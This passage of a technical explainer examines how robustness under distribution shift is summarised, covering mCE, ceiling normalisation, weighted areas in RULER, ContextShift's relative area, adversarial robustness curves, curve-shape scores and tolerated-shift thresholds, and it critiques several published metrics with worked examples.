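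The score can fall even when there is no shift. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get different answers on different occasions. Suppose a model is always right on half of the questions and right half of the time on the others, which gives it an accuracy of 0.75. Two thirds of its correct answers then come from the questions it always gets right, and one third are lucky answers to the uncertain ones. If the evaluator asks the selected questions again without changing anything, the model repeats all of the former and only half of the latter, so it scores 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.833. A sixth of the apparent performance is gone by chance alone. If p is the probability of a correct answer to a given question and answers on different occasions are independent, the expected score on repetition is

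$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

where E is the average over all questions. It equals 1 only if the model never answers correctly by luck.

This is an instance of regression to the mean. Pupils selected for getting full marks on one test will usually average lower on the next, even if they have forgotten nothing. The solution is to choose the items in one run and then measure every level, including level 0, in fresh runs. In the example, the curve would then start at 0.833, and only a fall below that would be evidence of harm from the shift.

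Even with fresh runs, each model is tested on a different set of items. With 1,000 photographs, A would be tested on the 950 it got right and B on an easier set of 750. The evaluator could use only photographs that both models got right, but this leaves out many of the harder ones, and the set changes whenever a new model is added.

### Dividing by an attainable ceiling

Heavy blur may remove so much detail that no model, and no person, could identify the object. To avoid blaming models for information that is no longer in the picture, an evaluator can divide the accuracy at each level by a ceiling U(s), the best accuracy attainable there:

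$$P_{\text{ceiling}}(s)=\frac{P(s)}{U(s)}$$

If guessing contributes much to the accuracy, she can first subtract the chance level from both P(s) and U(s).

Suppose the ceiling in the running example is 1.00 at levels 0 to 2, 0.75 at level 3 and 0.60 at level 4. Dividing by the ceiling at level 4 raises model B's score from 0.60 to 1.00, A's from 0.40 to 0.67 and C's from 0.10 to 0.17. With equally spaced levels, the area scores are 0.827 for A, 0.810 for B and 0.798 for C. This breaks the tie between A and C and puts B ahead of C. Dividing by a ceiling in effect gives more weight to the levels where the ceiling is low, so it favours models that do well under heavy shift.

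The ceiling is hard to determine. An evaluator might use human accuracy, but models can exceed it. She might use the best model so far, but then all earlier scores change when a better one appears. She might also train a model directly on the shifted data, but this can set a ceiling that no model trained on other data could reach.

For example, suppose a company wants to sort machine parts into sound and faulty from photographs, and the two types are equally frequent. In every factory, a part's visible shape indicates the correct label in 75% of cases. The factories that supply the training data also put a red tag on 90% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones, while the factory that supplies the test data does the opposite. Tag and shape are otherwise unrelated. A model trained in the test factory can learn its tagging pattern and reach an accuracy of 0.90. A model trained in the other factories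 gets no evidence that the pattern is reversed in the test factory. It scores 0.10 if it relies on the tag, and the best it can safely do is 0.75, by using only the shape. Dividing 0.75 by the ceiling of 0.90 gives 0.83. No training method could recover the remaining 0.17 without some knowledge of the test factory, but a reader might conclude that a better method could. The appropriate ceiling for judging training methods is 0.75, and evaluators rarely know that number outside constructed examples.

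### Dividing by a reference model's errors

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to allow for difficulty too, since fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. They measured the difficulty of each of the 15 kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C by the errors that a fixed model makes on it. Their reference model was AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. For a model f and a corruption c, the corruption error is the sum of the model's error rates E over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet:

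$$CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these 15 ratios, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower values are better.

If the errors are added up across severities before dividing, every model has the same divisor within one kind of corruption, so the choice of reference can't affect the ranking. In the running example, the errors at levels 1 to 4 add up to 1.30 for A, 1.26 for B and 1.45 for C. B comes first because the sum leaves out level 0, and this holds with any reference model. If the evaluator instead divides at each level and then averages the four ratios, the ranking depends on the reference. The scores are 84 for C, 100 for A and 137 for B with A as the reference, but 96 for A, 100 for B and 101 for C with B as the reference.

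When the 15 ratios are averaged into the mCE, the errors of the reference model, AlexNet, determine how much each corruption counts. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, but this holds only for one corruption at a time. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) lists AlexNet's average error for every corruption, including 56.5% for brightness and 88.6% for Gaussian noise, a random disturbance of the pixels. An additional percentage point of error on brightness therefore raises the mCE 1.57 times as much as one on Gaussian noise. There is no obvious reason why the errors of a network from 2012 should reflect how much each corruption matters to users. A baseline that is always wrong would give the two corruptions equal weight.

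The mean corruption error (mCE) differs from an error rate, though papers often print it with a percent sign. Rusak and colleagues' best model has an mCE of 22.0 but an average error rate of 17.1% over the 15 corruptions. An mCE can also exceed 100. Given AlexNet's errors, a model that guesses at random among the 1,000 ImageNet categories would have an mCE of about 129.

For models that start from different clean errors, Hendrycks and Dietterich added a relative version, which uses only the rise over clean error:

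$$\text{relative }CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

The two versions can give opposite impressions. The last column of this table is a recalculation from the published corruption errors and AlexNet's error rates, so it is accurate only to about one point:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
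|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 118 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105 |

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on all 15 corruptions, but its relative score is worse because corruption raises its error by an average of 37 percentage points, compared with 35 for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest in a figure caption that robustness in itself declined from AlexNet to ResNet, but in their abstract they call the changes in relative robustness negligible. The scores don't establish a decline, because AlexNet is already wrong on 43.5% of clean images, so its error has less room to rise than ResNet-50's. A model that always guesses has the same error on clean and corrupted images, so it gets a relative mCE of 0, which is better than any of the three networks' scores.

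The relative version also increases the differences in weight between corruptions. Brightness raises AlexNet's error by only 13 points and Gaussian noise raises it by 45, so a point of error on brightness counts about 3.5 times as much. Small divisors can let a single corruption dominate the average, as with the compact network SqueezeNet. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by 17 points and SqueezeNet's by 39, which gives SqueezeNet a relative score of about 230 on this corruption. Leaving out JPEG lowers SqueezeNet's average relative score from 118 to 110 over the other 14 corruptions, but lowers its ordinary mCE only from 104.4 to 102.4.

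### Own clean error or a reference model?

In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) calculated both types of score for the same models. The models used the previous 96 hours of sensor data to forecast measurements such as air pollution in Beijing or the power of a wind turbine. The researchers added eight kinds of fault to these data, including noise, drift, missing readings and a sensor stuck at its last value, at severities drawn evenly from the whole range. The forecast target stayed the same, so any increase in the mean squared error came from the fault.

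Their self-normalised score, called degradation, is a model's error with faults divided by its own error without them. The reference-normalised score is an mCE with a very simple forecaster in the role of AlexNet. This forecaster, SeasonalNaive, merely repeats the latest value or the latest day of data. On measurements from an electricity transformer the results were as follows, with lower values better in every column:

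| Model | Clean error | Average error with faults | Average degradation | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeasonalNaive | 0.634 | 0.728 | 1.148 | 1.000 |
| DLinear | 0.438 | 0.490 | 1.119 | 0.675 |
| GRU | 0.664 | 0.679 | 1.021 | 0.936 |
| ModernTCN | 0.462 | 0.514 | 1.114 | 0.709 |
| TSMixer | 0.475 | 0.519 | 1.093 | 0.716 |
| PatchTST | 0.431 | 0.501 | 1.163 | 0.691 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.496 | 0.580 | 1.170 | 0.797 |

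GRU, a recurrent neural network, has the lowest degradation by a wide margin, but its clean error is the highest in the table, higher than that of the forecaster that repeats yesterday's data. Only SeasonalNaive has a worse mCE. In the Beijing data, TSMixer has both the lowest degradation and the highest clean error. The two scores don't always conflict, and GRU is best on both for the wind turbine.

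A model can improve in both clean and faulty conditions and still get a worse self-normalised score, so a developer who used only that score would reject the improvement. Windmann and colleagues also tested RevIN, a method that rescales each stretch of input data to a common level and spread, then reverses the scaling in the forecast. On the transformer data, RevIN lowered GRU's clean error from 0.664 to 0.523 and its error under the most harmful fault from 0.707 to 0.667. Because the clean error fell by more, degradation under that fault rose from 1.064 to 1.273.

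Windmann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If a change doubles a model's error both with and without faults, the self-normalised score stays the same, while the reference-normalised score doubles. They still prefer degradation, the self-normalised score, as their measure of robustness because it doesn't depend on a reference model. They mainly want to find the fault that harms a model most. Degradation divides a model's error under every fault by the same clean error, so the fault with the highest degradation is also the one with the highest error. A reference model supplies a different divisor for each fault. If SeasonalNaive has low error under noise and high error under missing data, dividing by its error makes noise look worse for every other model. In their checks, the two types of score disagreed on the worst fault in most cases.

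Their relative mCE figures are almost the same as the ordinary mCE, for instance 0.926 and 0.936 for GRU on the transformer data. Faults raise GRU's average error by 0.015 and SeasonalNaive's by 0.094, so a score based on these rises should normally be much lower. The calculation may have subtracted the clean error once from the sum of errors instead of from each error. Hendrycks and Dietterich printed their formula without the inner brackets, which makes this mistake easy. Anyone comparing relative scores from different papers should check how each one was calculated.

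Later benchmarks have not settled on one divisor. Rusak and colleagues still described mCE as the established measure for ImageNet-C in 2021, and *ControlledShifts* (2026) divides by a reference model's result. Other benchmarks report performance under shift and its ratio to clean performance separately. According to Windmann and colleagues, an object detection benchmark by Michaelis and colleagues ranks models by their average performance under corruption and also reports clean performance and the ratio of the two. Windmann and colleagues themselves report the clean error, the error under the worst fault and the degradation. Any two of these numbers determine the third, but a reader who sees only GRU's degradation of 1.021 can't tell that the model forecasts worse than a copy of yesterday's data.

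## Area, weights and the range of integration

Normalisation determines how good a given accuracy is at one level of shift, but the evaluator still has to decide how much each level counts. The plain area score weights every part of the shift range equally, and even equal weighting is an assumption about how people will use the model.

### The area as an expected performance

Suppose the blur in a user's next photograph is equally likely to take any value between 0 and S. Its probability density is then 1/S over the whole range, and the app's expected accuracy on that photograph is

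$$E[P(s)]=\int_0^S P(s)\,\frac{1}{S}\,ds$$

This is the area score. If some amounts of blur are more common than others, their density w(s) takes the place of 1/S:

$$\text{weighted score}=\int_0^S w(s)\,P(s)\,ds,\qquad \int_0^S w(s)\,ds=1$$

With separate levels, the evaluator multiplies each accuracy by its weight, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the weights. Every set of weights therefore describes a possible population of photographs, and the three models in the running example rank differently in different populations:

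| Weights on levels 0 to 4 | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 (trapezoidal rule) | 0.744 | 0.704 | 0.744 | A and C, then B |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.700 | A, C, B |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.637 | 0.674 | 0.560 | B, A, C |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.823 | 0.722 | 0.840 | C, A, B |

The trapezoidal rule is in the table because it is also a weighting. Each inner level borders two strips and each end level only one, so the end levels get half the weight. A plain average of the five accuracies gives them full weight, which is enough to break the tie between A and C because C is at chance at level 4. Changing the spacing of the levels also changes the weights.

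Moderately unequal weights can reverse a ranking. If the weights rise in equal steps, B overtakes A once level 4 counts about 1.9 times as much as level 0. An evaluator who doesn't know whether heavy blur is twice as common as no blur or half as common therefore can't tell which model is better on average.

The developer of the photo app could find out by measuring the blur in a sample of users' photographs. If 70% are at level 0, 15% at level 1, 10% at level 2, 4% at level 3 and 1% at level 4, the weighted scores are 0.908 for A, 0.741 for B and 0.926 for C. C's sharp drop in performance under heavy blur has little effect on its score because only 5% of the photographs are beyond level 2.

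Such a score estimates accuracy in use only if two further conditions hold. The tested range must include all the shift that occurs in use, and accuracy at each level of the test must equal accuracy on real photographs with that much blur. The second condition fails easily. The developer blurred copies of the same photographs, so her test contains equally difficult scenes at every level. Real photographs tend to be blurred when the light is poor, and dark scenes may be harder to sort for other reasons too. If so, the test overestimates accuracy at the higher levels, and measuring the weights perfectly won't correct the error.

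### RULER's two weighted averages

Few benchmarks state what distribution of shift they assume. RULER, the set of artificial long-text tasks mentioned above with LongScore, is an exception. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 17 language models on inputs of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, using 13 tasks with 500 examples of each at every length. In some tasks, the model must find one or more facts hidden in irrelevant text. In others, it must follow a chain of variable assignments, list the most frequent words, or answer a question about a paragraph placed among unrelated ones. A model's accuracy at each length is its average over the 13 tasks.

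Hsieh and colleagues write that the weight of each length should ideally come from the lengths that users actually submit. They lacked such data, so they calculated two averages to represent users who mostly submit long or short texts, one with weights that rise linearly with length and one with weights that fall. The published averages match weights of 1 to 6 in order of length, so the weights change by one with each doubling of length rather than in proportion to the number of tokens. In the rising average, the longest input gets 6/21, or 29%, of the weight. Weights proportional to the number of tokens would give it 51%.

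They also report an "effective length", the longest input on which a model scores above 85.6%. That figure is the accuracy of an older model, Llama2-7B, on 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had a claimed length of at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten exceeded the threshold there. The table shows seven of the models, with accuracies in percent and ranks among all 17 in brackets:

| Model | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length | Rising weights | Falling weights |
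|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64K | 89.0 (2) | 94.1 (2) |
| GLM4, 9 billion parameters | 94.7 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 64K | 88.0 (3) | 91.7 (6) |
| Llama3.1, 70 billion | 96.5 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 64K | 85.5 (4) | 93.7 (3) |
| Yi, 34 billion | 93.3 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 77.3 | 32K | 84.8 (6) | 90.1 (10) |
| GradientAI/Llama3, 70 billion | 95.1 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 16K | 82.6 (8) | 90.3 (8) |
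| Qwen2, 72 billion | 96.9 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 | 32K | 79.6 (9) | 92.3 (4) |
| Mistral-v0.2, 7 billion | 93.6 | 75.4 | 49.0 | 13.8 | 16K | 55.6 (13) | 81.2 (12) |

Gemini-1.5-Pro and GPT-4 come first and second with either set of weights, and the four weakest models stay in the same order. But Qwen2 drops from fourth to ninth when long inputs count more, while GLM4, a much smaller model, rises from sixth to third. The two models' curves cross between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

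The effective length is the same for GradientAI's version of Llama3 and for Mistral-v0.2, although the first scores 72.1% on the longest inputs and the second 13.8%. GradientAI's model missed the threshold at 32,000 tokens by 0.2 percentage points, and its scores on longer inputs do not affect its effective length.

The plain average over the six lengths ranks the 17 models almost exactly as the rising weights do. Only Mixtral-8x22B and Phi3-medium, in tenth and eleventh place, swap. Among the top eleven models under falling weights, accuracies span less than 4 points on the shortest inputs and more than 60 on the longest. The long inputs therefore determine the ranking even when all lengths have equal weight. A level's influence on a ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of results there, so an evaluator who wants short texts to matter has to give them extra weight.

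The results table in the *RULER* code repository had grown to 44 models by April 2026, and its rankings diverge further. Mistral-Large-2411 drops from 6th with falling weights to 18th with rising ones, while MegaBeam-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, climbs from 15th to 6th. Mistral-Large does better on the threshold measure, with an effective length of 64,000 tokens against MegaBeam-Mistral's 32,000.

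For ten newer models, including the Qwen3 family, the table gives the accuracy at each length and a plain average, but lists both weighted averages as "TBD". The models' developers supplied these results. Readers can calculate the weighted averages from the accuracies at each length. Qwen3-14B has a plain average of 94.6, which does not show how much its rank depends on the weights. It would score 96.4 with falling weights, just above the listed leader's 96.3, but 92.8 with rising weights, below the listed third place.

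Averaging models over different ranges can reverse their ranking, as one of the new entries shows. EXAONE-4.0-1.2B has a claimed length of 64,000 tokens and no result at 128,000, so its average of 84.2 covers five lengths. Mixtral-8x22B averages 81.9 over all six, but it is more accurate than EXAONE at each of the five lengths they share, where it averages 91.9. Its score of 31.7 at 128,000 tokens lowers its overall average by 10 points.

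### Where the range begins and ends

Choosing a range means giving everything outside it a weight of zero. In the running example, this can put any of the three models first, even with equally spaced levels and equal weights inside the range:

| Shift range | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 0 to 2 | 0.888 | 0.738 | 0.950 | C, A, B |
| Levels 0 to 4 | 0.744 | 0.704 | 0.744 | A and C, then B |
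| Levels 1 to 4 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.675 | B, A, C |
| Levels 2 to 4 | 0.600 | 0.670 | 0.538 | B, A, C |

The models rank in opposite orders in the two halves of the range. A test that stops at level 2 never reaches the blur at which C fails, and one that starts there leaves out most of A and C's advantage over B. Extending the range beyond the point where all models guess adds the same area to each. This keeps their order but shrinks the differences between their scores, so a gap of 0.04 may be large or small depending on how much of the range leaves every model guessing.

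The starting point gets less attention than the end, but the third row of the table shows that leaving out the strip between levels 0 and 1 is enough to put B ahead of A. A recent benchmark leaves it out by definition. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, study object detectors, which are models that locate and name the objects in a picture. They change an object's surroundings, or its size, angle or position, and compute a relative area for each kind of change:

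$$\text{rAUC}=\frac{1}{P(0)\,(s_n-s_1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{P(s_i)+P(s_{i+1})}{2}\,(s_{i+1}-s_i)$$

The sum starts at s₁, the mildest change, so clean performance appears only as the divisor. For the running example, the formula gives 0.719 for A, 0.920 for B and 0.711 for C. Retention, which includes the strip from level 0, is 0.783 for both A and C. Leaving out the clean level makes sense if the score should describe only shifted data, but relative areas from different papers are comparable only if they start at the same level.

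ContextShift measures performance by average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. A relative area of 1 means that average precision under the changes equals the clean average precision. Averaged over five detectors, the relative area was 0.57 for rotated objects, 0.81 for shrunken ones, 0.94 for displaced ones and 1.05 for enlarged ones, which were easier to detect than the originals.

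Zlotnikov and colleagues built an axis for backgrounds from data. They counted how often each type of object occurs in each type of scene and compared this with the frequency expected if objects and scenes were unrelated. The resulting compatibility runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a combination that is as common as expected by chance. A pizza has a compatibility of 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden. They then pasted the object from each of 1,079 single-object photographs onto 30 backgrounds of varying compatibility.

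The detectors did best near the middle of the axis and worse towards both ends, where the background was least or most compatible with the object. To rule out an effect of the pasting, Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted the objects in unaltered photographs into five equal groups by compatibility and found the same pattern. Average precision was 23 to 35% lower in the least compatible group than in the middle one, and 6 to 14% lower in the most compatible group. They suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns from familiar scenes, and that a scene that is only similar doesn't fit them.

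The area under such a humped curve is still an average, but it no longer summarises a decline, and its weights become harder to defend. In the unaltered photographs, compatibility ranges from −0.42 to 0.70, and the most compatible fifth of the objects spans 0.04 to 0.70. Weighting the axis equally would therefore give that fifth 59% of the total weight.

The relative area also says little about the type of error. These are the results for pasted backgrounds, with changes relative to each detector's own counts on the original photographs:

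| Detector | Relative area | Missed objects | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26M | 0.93 | +159% | −48% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +227% | −42% |
| D-FINE | 0.87 | +152% | −33% |
| Deformable DETR | 0.81 | +90% | −61% |
| RF-DETR | 0.78 | +184% | −53% |

Faster R-CNN has the second-best relative area but the largest increase in missed objects, while Deformable DETR has the second-worst area and the smallest increase. This may be partly because the increases are relative, so a detector that misses very few objects on the original photographs can double its misses with only a few more. But all five detectors missed far more objects and produced fewer false alarms, and average precision partly offsets one change against the other. This is a problem for someone using a detector to spot pedestrians, because missing a pedestrian is worse than a false alarm.

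### One perturbation size or the whole curve

Research on adversarial perturbations offers the most thorough study of what happens when the range shrinks to a single point. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers from three large machine learning conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one perturbation size. They then measured five published classifiers at three sizes that are common in the literature. The size is the largest change to any colour value, and 1/255 is one step on the usual scale of 256 values. The figures are error rates under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

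| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin regularisation for several distance measures | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, is the best method at the smallest attack size, 1/255, and the worst of the four protective methods at the largest, 8/255. Researchers could therefore favour their own method, whether it is adversarial training or a rival, by choosing which size to report.

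Risse and colleagues also prove that no fixed list of perturbation sizes guarantees a reliable ranking. For any two finite lists with no size in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every size on the first list and the other has the lower error at every size on the second. In the proof, both classifiers separate the data perfectly but draw the boundary between the classes in different places, and an attack succeeds when it can push an example across the boundary. Suppose 20% of the examples lie at distance 1 from the first classifier's boundary, 40% at distance 2 from the second's, and 40% at distance 3 from the first's, with each example far from the other boundary. At size 1, the first classifier's error is 20% and the second's is 0%. At size 2 the errors are 20% and 40%, and at size 3 they are 60% and 40%. The lead changes twice, and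 adding more groups of examples can make it change any number of times.

Testing at a single size also lets developers tune for that size. For two of the datasets that Risse and colleagues tested, the error curve bends at about the size that the training method was designed to withstand. This could mean that training had moved the boundary only just beyond the tested distance. Measuring the whole curve reveals such a bend but can't prevent it.

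Even with the whole curve drawn, someone must still judge which perturbation sizes matter, especially where curves cross, as Risse and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest looking at the distance between images of different classes. In their samples, the closest such pair was 0.88 apart for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs, where 1 is the difference between the darkest and the brightest value. One reason to end the range at half this distance is that an attacker can then turn both images into the same picture, and a classifier can give that picture only one answer. For the traffic signs, half the distance is 0.035, so the size of 0.3 that is customary for digits would be far too large.

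An area seems to avoid the need to choose a size. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose one for ranking defended models. RobustBench, a standard ranking of such models, uses a single size for each measure of distance. When Scionis and colleagues varied the size, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under one distance measure, and all ten models for ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, moved at least two places under another.

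The Defense Optimality Index is based on the smallest perturbation that makes a model misclassify each image. These perturbations give a curve of the share of images still correctly classified at each perturbation size. The index takes the area under this curve, up to the size at which every model misclassifies every image, and divides it by the area for an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best tested model. Because all models share this divisor, it doesn't change their ranking, but adding a stronger model to the comparison would lower the others' values.

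For a curve that falls to zero, the area equals the average size of the perturbation needed to fool the model, counting images that the model gets wrong without any attack as zero. Extending the range further does not increase the area. This is an advantage over blur, where accuracy usually levels off at chance and the area keeps growing. The index also does not depend on one chosen attack size, but it still assumes that all sizes are equally likely, up to the largest that any image withstands. Suppose model X withstands every attack below size 2 on all images, while model Y withstands attacks up to size 10 on 30% of the images and none on the rest. X has an area of 2 and Y an area of 3, so Y ranks higher, although an attacker limited to size 1 can fool Y on 70% of the images and X on none.

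### Equal areas under different curves

Models A and C have the same area score, but which is better depends on the situation. If each user has a characteristic amount of blur, because some hands shake more than others, the users with the shakiest hands get 40% accuracy from A and 10%, the accuracy of guessing, from C. A developer concerned about these users should choose A. If the app can measure blur and ask for another photograph whenever it exceeds level 2, C is better, with an average accuracy of 0.950 on the accepted range compared with 0.888 for A. The equal areas mean only that the two models make the same number of errors on average when all amounts of blur are equally common and the app has to answer every time.

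One response is to add a number that describes the shape of the curve. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data, by perturbing the training data in increasing amounts. They described the shape of the resulting curve with two measures adapted from economics, the Gini coefficient and the Palma ratio, which are used there to measure income inequality.

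Both scores begin with the accumulated area. With the shift rescaled to run from 0 to 1, let C(a) be the area under the performance curve from 0 to a. For an ideal network with an accuracy of 1 throughout, C(a) is a straight diagonal line. The Gi-score is the area between this diagonal and the network's own line, divided by the area under the diagonal, which is 1/2:

$$\text{Gi}=1-2\int_0^1 C(a)\,da=1-\int_0^1 2(1-a)\,P(a)\,da$$

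Changing the order of integration gives the right-hand side, so the Gi-score is 1 minus a weighted average of accuracy, with weights that fall linearly from 2 at no shift to 0 at the largest shift. Despite its name, the Gi-score doesn't measure inequality. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone is equally poor, but a classifier with an accuracy of 0.10 at every level of shift has a Gi-score of 0.90, almost the worst possible.

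The Pal-score comes closer to measuring shape. It divides the area under C(a) over the upper 60% of the shift range by the area over the lowest 10%. A flat curve gets a ratio of 84 at any height, and a falling curve gets less. With straight lines between the levels, the running example gives these scores:

| Model | Area score | Gi-score (lower is better) | Pal-score (84 for a flat curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
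| A | 0.744 | 0.161 | 73.3 |
| B | 0.704 | 0.273 | 81.2 |
| C | 0.744 | 0.118 | 76.9 |
| Same answer every time | 0.100 | 0.900 | 84.0 |

Both scores rank C above A because C's accuracy stays high for longer. B is the worst of the three by Gi-score but the best by Pal-score. The Pal-score has the same weakness as retention, since it gives the useless classifier the ideal value.

Schiff and colleagues tested the scores on 550 networks from a competition in predicting generalisation gaps, perturbing each training image by mixing it with another. They judged each score by how much information it added about the gap beyond the network's design and training settings. The best version of the Gi-score averaged 21.4 on this scale, compared with 17.5 for accuracy at a single strength of mixing and 21.4 for the competition's winner. Combining the Gi-score with the single-strength accuracy raised the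 average to 23.6, so the whole curve contained useful information that one point lacked, at least for this purpose.

Schiff and colleagues also compared the Gi-score with the plain mean of the curve, using their own networks and four other perturbations, such as rotation and changes of colour. The Gi-score was more informative in 15 of 16 comparisons, often by a small margin. The reason is unclear, and they note that their scores lack a theoretical explanation. For rotation, the axis ran from the largest turn in one direction, through the upright image, to the largest turn in the other. The falling weights therefore count turns in one direction more than turns in the other, which has no obvious justification. If a network handles both directions equally well, the formula reduces to 1 minus the mean accuracy, so the two scores contain the same information. Any advantage must come from differences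 between the two directions, from details of the calculation or from chance.

### What a mean cannot identify

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a more general objection to averages. They arrange tasks by difficulty and plot a model's expected success at each difficulty h, which gives a performance curve with difficulty in place of shift. Two models can have the same mean success even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The mean alone is therefore not enough to identify which curve produced it or to predict performance when the mix of difficulties changes. Dhar and colleagues conclude that a meaningful evaluation must depend on the shape of the curve.

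The mathematical part of this argument is correct, and models A and C illustrate it. Both score 0.744, but C scores higher than A when light blur is more common (0.840 to 0.823) and lower when heavy blur is more common (0.560 to 0.637), which can't be worked out from the common score. The conclusion is too strong, however, because a user who knows the mix of difficulties and cares only about the number of errors needs only the mean under that mix. Dhar and colleagues themselves define generality earlier in the paper as a model's expected performance over its task environment, which is a mean. The problem also isn't limited to means, since many different curves can produce the same value of any single number, including the one they propose instead.

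That number, which follows work by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, is based on the spread of success over difficulty:

$$\sigma^2=\int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,P(h)\,dh,\qquad \bar h=\frac{\int_0^\infty h\,P(h)\,dh}{\int_0^\infty P(h)\,dh},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

The generality score Γ rises as the spread σ falls, because a small spread is supposed to mean that the model succeeds on the easier tasks and then declines cleanly. But the formula for σ² multiplies by P(h) and, unlike an ordinary variance, doesn't divide by the total success. If a model's success rate halves at every difficulty, σ² halves and Γ rises by 41%, so the model scores as more general even though it fails more often.

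The running example shows how serious this is. The table treats the level of blur as difficulty and integrates over the tested range. Its last column divides σ² by the total success first, to see whether that repairs the measure:

| Model | Area score | Γ as defined | Γ with the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.000 | 0.433 | 0.866 |
| A | 0.744 | 0.527 | 0.909 |
| B | 0.704 | 0.521 | 0.875 |
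| C | 0.744 | 0.579 | 0.999 |
| Same answer every time | 0.100 | 1.369 | 0.866 |

As defined, Γ is highest for the useless classifier and lowest for the perfect one. The division removes the reward for failure, but these two models then tie for last place because both have flat curves and height no longer matters. Even with the division, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond has twice the generality of one that solves everything up to difficulty 4. Γ distinguishes A from C, which the area score can't do, but a user who chose the model with the higher Γ would often get the worse one.

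## The largest shift a model tolerates

An average over a range of shift doesn't reveal where in the range a model stops being good enough. If the developer of the photo app has decided that it must sort at least 70% of photographs correctly, she may simply want to know how much blur it can take. That amount is the tolerated shift, the smallest amount of shift at which performance falls to a stated threshold τ:

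$$D_\tau=\inf\{s: P(s)\le\tau\}$$

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, which one can read as the minimum. Model A's accuracy falls from 0.80 at level 2 to 0.60 at level 3. If it falls in a straight line, it reaches a threshold of 0.75 a quarter of the way along, at 2.25. The other values follow in the same way:

| Threshold | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.5 | C, A, B |
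| 0.70 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.625 | C, then A and B |
| 0.65 | 2.75 | 3.375 | 2.75 | B, then A and C |

The evaluator no longer has to choose a shift range, as long as she tests far enough for every curve to reach the threshold. With a threshold of 0.55, the five levels don't go far enough, because B's tolerated shift is beyond level 4. She doesn't need weights either, and the spacing of the levels no longer affects the ranking. Placing the levels at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 moved B from last to first on the area score. With a threshold of 0.65, the same spacing changes the tolerated shifts to 3.5 for A and C and 5.5 for B, but their order stays the same.

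However, she has to choose a threshold, and each of the three in the table ranks the models differently. The choice matters most for models with flat curves. Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.69 raises B's tolerated shift from 2.5 to 2.75 but C's only from 2.625 to 2.65, so B overtakes C. Measurement error also matters most for flat curves. With 1,000 test photographs, an accuracy near 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.014, which corresponds to about a third of a level on B's curve but less than 0.04 of a level on C's.

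Tolerated shift also ignores how performance changes on either side of the threshold. A and C tie at a threshold of 0.65, although A still has an accuracy of 0.40 at level 4, where C performs at chance. RULER's effective length, which is a tolerated shift for input length, hid the same kind of difference.

A threshold is most useful when the shift has a meaningful unit. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) fit a simulation to tabular data, such as a survey on mental health in the technology industry. They strengthen or weaken one relationship between variables step by step and test a classifier on the simulated data. The smallest change that pushes performance below a safety threshold is the "breaking point". A breaking point of −0.35 means the relationship can weaken by 35% before performance falls below the threshold. A domain expert can judge whether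 such a change is plausible, provided the simulation is realistic. The simulation assumes, among other things, linear equations and no unmeasured common causes.
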